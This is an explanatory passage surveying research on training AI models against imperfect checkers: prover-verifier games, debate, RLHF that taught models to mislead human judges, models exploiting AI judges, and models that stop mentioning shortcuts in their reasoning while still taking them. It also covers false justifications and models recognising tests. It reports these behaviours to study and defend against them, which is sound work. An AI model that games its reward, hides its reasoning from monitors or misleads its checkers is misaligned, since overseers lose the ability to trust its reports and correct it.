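A rubric rewards what an answer contains, but developers can also reward answers for being easy to check. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game* on school arithmetic problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small AI verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They repeatedly retrained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the sneaky prover's solutions as part of the training data.

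They then gave solutions to people with limited time to judge them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This suggests that training a model to write for a small AI verifier also makes its solutions clearer to people, but that the same training could make a deceptive model's mistakes harder for them to catch. The model trained for clarity also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

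Ordinary preference training doesn't reliably bring this benefit. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that it can make wrong solutions harder to recognise from the steps they show. The game partly avoided this problem by using an answer key to decide which solutions were correct, but treatment plans don't have one.

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a debate between AI models could help a weaker model, acting as judge, supply the missing labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer and defends it, and a critic agrees or disagrees. The judge then labels the answer right or wrong, and a developer could use that label as a reward. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Unlike in many earlier debate experiments, no model has to argue for an answer it has not chosen.

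The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points. In one of those three, the gain was 7 points with a simpler prompt. The judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, endorsing fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

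Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Removing the later rounds of argument didn't change the results, so a single independent criticism may be enough. However, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the labels. They didn't train a model on the labels or use human judges.

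### Waiting to see what happens

Events eventually show whether some answers were right. At the end of March, the café's bank balance will be £2,000 below the forecast because of the forgotten tax bill, which all five spreadsheet checks missed. Anyone can see the shortfall without knowing accounting, but it appears three months late and doesn't identify the cause, since a few weeks of poor sales could have had the same effect. If the café had unexpectedly earned an extra £2,000, the balance would have matched the forecast and hidden the error.

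When an AI gives a probability p for an event, a developer can train it with the penalty (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of meeting its profit target. A forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 90% has an average penalty of 0.25. But on any single forecast, the overconfident one has a 70% chance of scoring better, because it has the lower penalty if the company meets its target. The model therefore needs many outcomes before this penalty reliably favours honesty.

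Medical outcomes can be even noisier. Suppose 5% of patients on the right dose of a blood thinner have a stroke or serious bleed within a year, compared with 7% on the wrong dose. Researchers would need to follow about 2,200 patients on each dose for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to assign doses at random or adjust for patients' health, because doctors tend to give lower doses to frailer people, who have more strokes and bleeds anyway.

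Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on old cases, showing the model only what people knew at the time and scoring it against what happened next. However, the outcome may have appeared in the model's earlier training data, so an unpublished patient record would be a safer test of forecasting than a famous company's collapse.

Outcomes also depend on whether anyone followed the advice. If the doctor changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg, her patient's recovery doesn't show whether 5 mg would have caused harm. Outcomes can therefore directly reveal only the errors that doctors miss. A developer who also collects corrections can learn about the errors they catch, provided that the software records which advice the doctor followed.

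## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check?

Outcomes arrive late and experts have little time, so developers mostly reward a model when a checker approves its answer. The model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers look right. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a developer gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection:

| Answer | Checker's verdict | Reward | What training encourages |
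|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approved | 1 | More answers like this |
| Right | Rejected | 0 | Fewer answers like this, although it was right |
| Wrong | Approved | 1 | Mistakes that the checker misses |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | Fewer of the mistakes that the checker notices |

If a model answers correctly with probability a, and the checker approves a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, the average reward is a × t + (1 − a) × f. Raising a by one percentage point therefore adds t − f points of reward, while raising f by one point adds 1 − a.

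Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the checker approves 95% of its right answers. If the checker approves only 10% of wrong answers, a one-point gain in accuracy raises the approval rate by 0.85 points, and a one-point gain in persuasiveness, meaning the share of wrong answers approved, raises it by 0.4 points. But the junior clinicians who looked for hallucinations missed about 84% of them. If a checker misses that share of wrong answers, a point of accuracy adds only 0.11 points, while a point of persuasiveness still adds 0.4, more than three times as much. Which one the model learns also depends on which is easier to learn.

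Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### People approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

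Live human verdicts would have been too expensive for training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading questions, they used reward models fitted to earlier human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

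| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

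The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people's detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and their verdicts became less reliable than chance.

People hadn't become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer and ran slightly more tests with the trained model. But the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more plausible invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself instead of substitutes for it, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

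The models had only about 7 billion parameters each. People might have caught more errors with an hour per question, though few people spend that long checking a chatbot's answer.

### Better judges resisted longer

AI judges don't get tired or run out of time, but training can exploit them too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic. AI judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same family, on problems kept out of training:

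| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78%, then 99% | 61%, then 43% |
| 3 billion | 69%, then 90% | 61%, then 59% |
| 7 billion | 66%, then 78% | 61%, then 61% |

With the smallest judge, the model lost 18 points of accuracy while winning almost universal approval. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the model could have improved. (An even smaller model made no clear gain with either reward.)

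Late in training, even the largest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. One solution it accepted had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

In Wang's experiments, models learned to exploit their judges during training, even though nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models. Some researchers think a judge becomes easy to exploit when it is weaker than the model it judges, but in two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was exploited sooner. This suggests that a judge's own skill at telling right from wrong answers matters more than its lead, though twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to settle the question. Size is also a poor guide to skill. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers, one came to accept 37% of the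 wrong answers it would at first have rejected, and another came to accept 85%.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. To estimate what happens when training also acts on this reasoning, Google analysed one of its existing training runs. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, according to the safety report for Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

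The model was still taking shortcuts. Signs of them in its solutions rose by 26% over the same training, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

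If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model can stop taking the shortcut, or it can keep taking it and stop mentioning it without losing any reward. In the second case, the developer loses a useful check. Suppose 10% of solutions initially involve a shortcut. Among solutions that mention none, the share containing one would rise from about 1% at the start of training to 5% at the end. Far fewer solutions would mention a shortcut, but the lack of a mention would be weaker evidence that a solution contains none.

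OpenAI had found something similar earlier. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a weaker model could catch a stronger one's shortcuts by reading its reasoning, and that adding this monitor to the reward helped when optimization pressure was light. Under enough pressure, models learned to hide their intent, as the blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such training. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications.

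False justifications matter because a plausible account can lead a checker to miss problems. Exame also describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped. Still, the result resembles Google DeepMind's study, in which fact-checkers accepted more of the AI's mistakes after reading its reasoning and verdict.

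### Training with debate

An opponent who points out errors should make it harder for a model to earn reward by only seeming right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

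In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text aimed at swaying the judge, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result. Debate's stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts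 to fall.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic mostly bluffed. Letting the solver reply to the critique then recovered much of the lost accuracy.

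Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment, according to Kenton and colleagues. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic increasingly persuaded a weak judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict how long it could reason. The two experiments disagree less than they appear to, since Kenton and colleagues also think that debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

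Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Making the model write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy fall faster afterward, even though step-by-step layouts have helped people find errors in arithmetic.

Debate training also took longer. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The experiments used only mathematics and an AI judge, so it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to treatment plans or human judges.

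### Meeting the rubric without answering better

A rubric specifies exactly what the checker should look for, but using it as a reward also teaches the model those criteria. Direct evidence that models exploit this is limited to cases like the medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the checklist-trained model that wrote overviews instead of answers.

In the rubric for the apixaban question, for example, the correct dose is worth only five of the ten points, so an answer with the wrong dose can still earn the other five. Two of those five are for listing the signs of bleeding, which a model can learn once and repeat for every patient on a blood thinner, whereas the right dose depends on the patient.

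Kenton and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in mathematics. The skill a model learned for convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the skill it learned for solving problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

A developer could give no reward unless the dose is right. That removes the incentive to collect easy points, but a model that rarely gets the dose right would receive almost no reward and have little to learn from. The developer would also have to know in advance which criteria are critical.

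### Keeping a check out of training

If training against a check makes it less reliable, a developer can keep a separate check out of training. Google's safety report, quoted in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix training tasks that reward bad behaviour.

A check kept out of training doesn't improve the model directly, but a developer can use it to decide when to stop training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, stopping the baseline at its peak would have come within about two points of debate's best accuracy, without training a critic. Finding the peak requires known answers, but only for a sample of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 63%, experts would have to judge about 340 answers at each of two stages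 of training. At ten minutes an answer, that is about 57 hours of work per stage.

A reserved check also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose a training method always produces a flawed model, and an audit catches the flaw 80% of the time. A developer who retrains after every failure has an 89% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10), and the model that passes is no better than the others. The developer should therefore report how many models failed before one passed, and change the method after a failure instead of trying again with the same one.

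Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Exame reports that in one OpenAI test, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts. In the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding tool, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Apollo Research describes an increase in "metagaming", its term for models' reasoning about feedback and oversight. Test cases drawn from ordinary use are harder for models to recognise, but somebody has to find the right answers.

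### Audits and different checkers

Expert audits are meant to catch wrong answers that earn a reward, the most damaging row of the first table. The best evidence for audits is indirect. Wen and colleagues got a more accurate and less misleading model when they rewarded actual correctness, which is what a perfect audit would measure. But they consider expert verdicts without time limits too expensive for training at scale.

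A developer could have experts audit a few approved answers and penalise errors heavily. If approval earns a reward of 1, and the experts audit 2% of approved answers and catch every error in them, a penalty of 50 cancels the reward for a wrong answer on average (0.02 × 50 = 1). Rare, large penalties would make training erratic, however, and the model could learn what the auditors miss. Once the audit affects the reward, the developer also needs a separate sample that doesn't affect it. Auditors need more time than ordinary checkers because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a developer who spot-checks a few answers can also be misled.

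Another defence is to change the checker. Wang's larger judges were fooled less than smaller ones from the same family, but this meant running a larger model on every training answer. Debate kept a weak judge useful for longer. Adding more judges of the same kind seems less promising. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and none of their methods of combining the verdicts significantly improved accuracy. When similar models discussed a case, a correct minority switched to the majority's verdict more often than an incorrect one did. In panels that mixed different models, incorrect minorities switched more often.

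Wang, Wen and Kenton all kept the same judge throughout training. OpenAI's prover-verifier game did retrain its verifier, but that required an answer key.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers haven't solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested one that was almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

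### Rewarding admitted uncertainty

A model has less incentive to bluff if training also rewards it for saying "I don't know." Suppose the reward is 0.5 for saying so and 1 for an approved answer. With the good checker from the start of this section, who approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, answering has the higher expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above about 47%.

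If the checker approves 84% of wrong answers, even an answer that is certainly wrong earns an average reward of 0.84, so the model should never say it is unsure. The developer could raise the reward for saying so to 0.9, and the model would then do better to answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. But if the checker approves 89% of right answers instead of 95%, the model would do better to say it is unsure even when it is certain of its answer. The developer has to set this reward more precisely when the checker is weaker, and setting it too high produces a model that passes easy questions back to people.

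There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google trained the model to report negative results honestly and to stop and ask for human confirmation, but gives no measure of the effect. *why do models task game* offers indirect support, finding that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro took shortcuts depended partly on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. Expecting some credit for an honest partial answer may therefore change how a model behaves.
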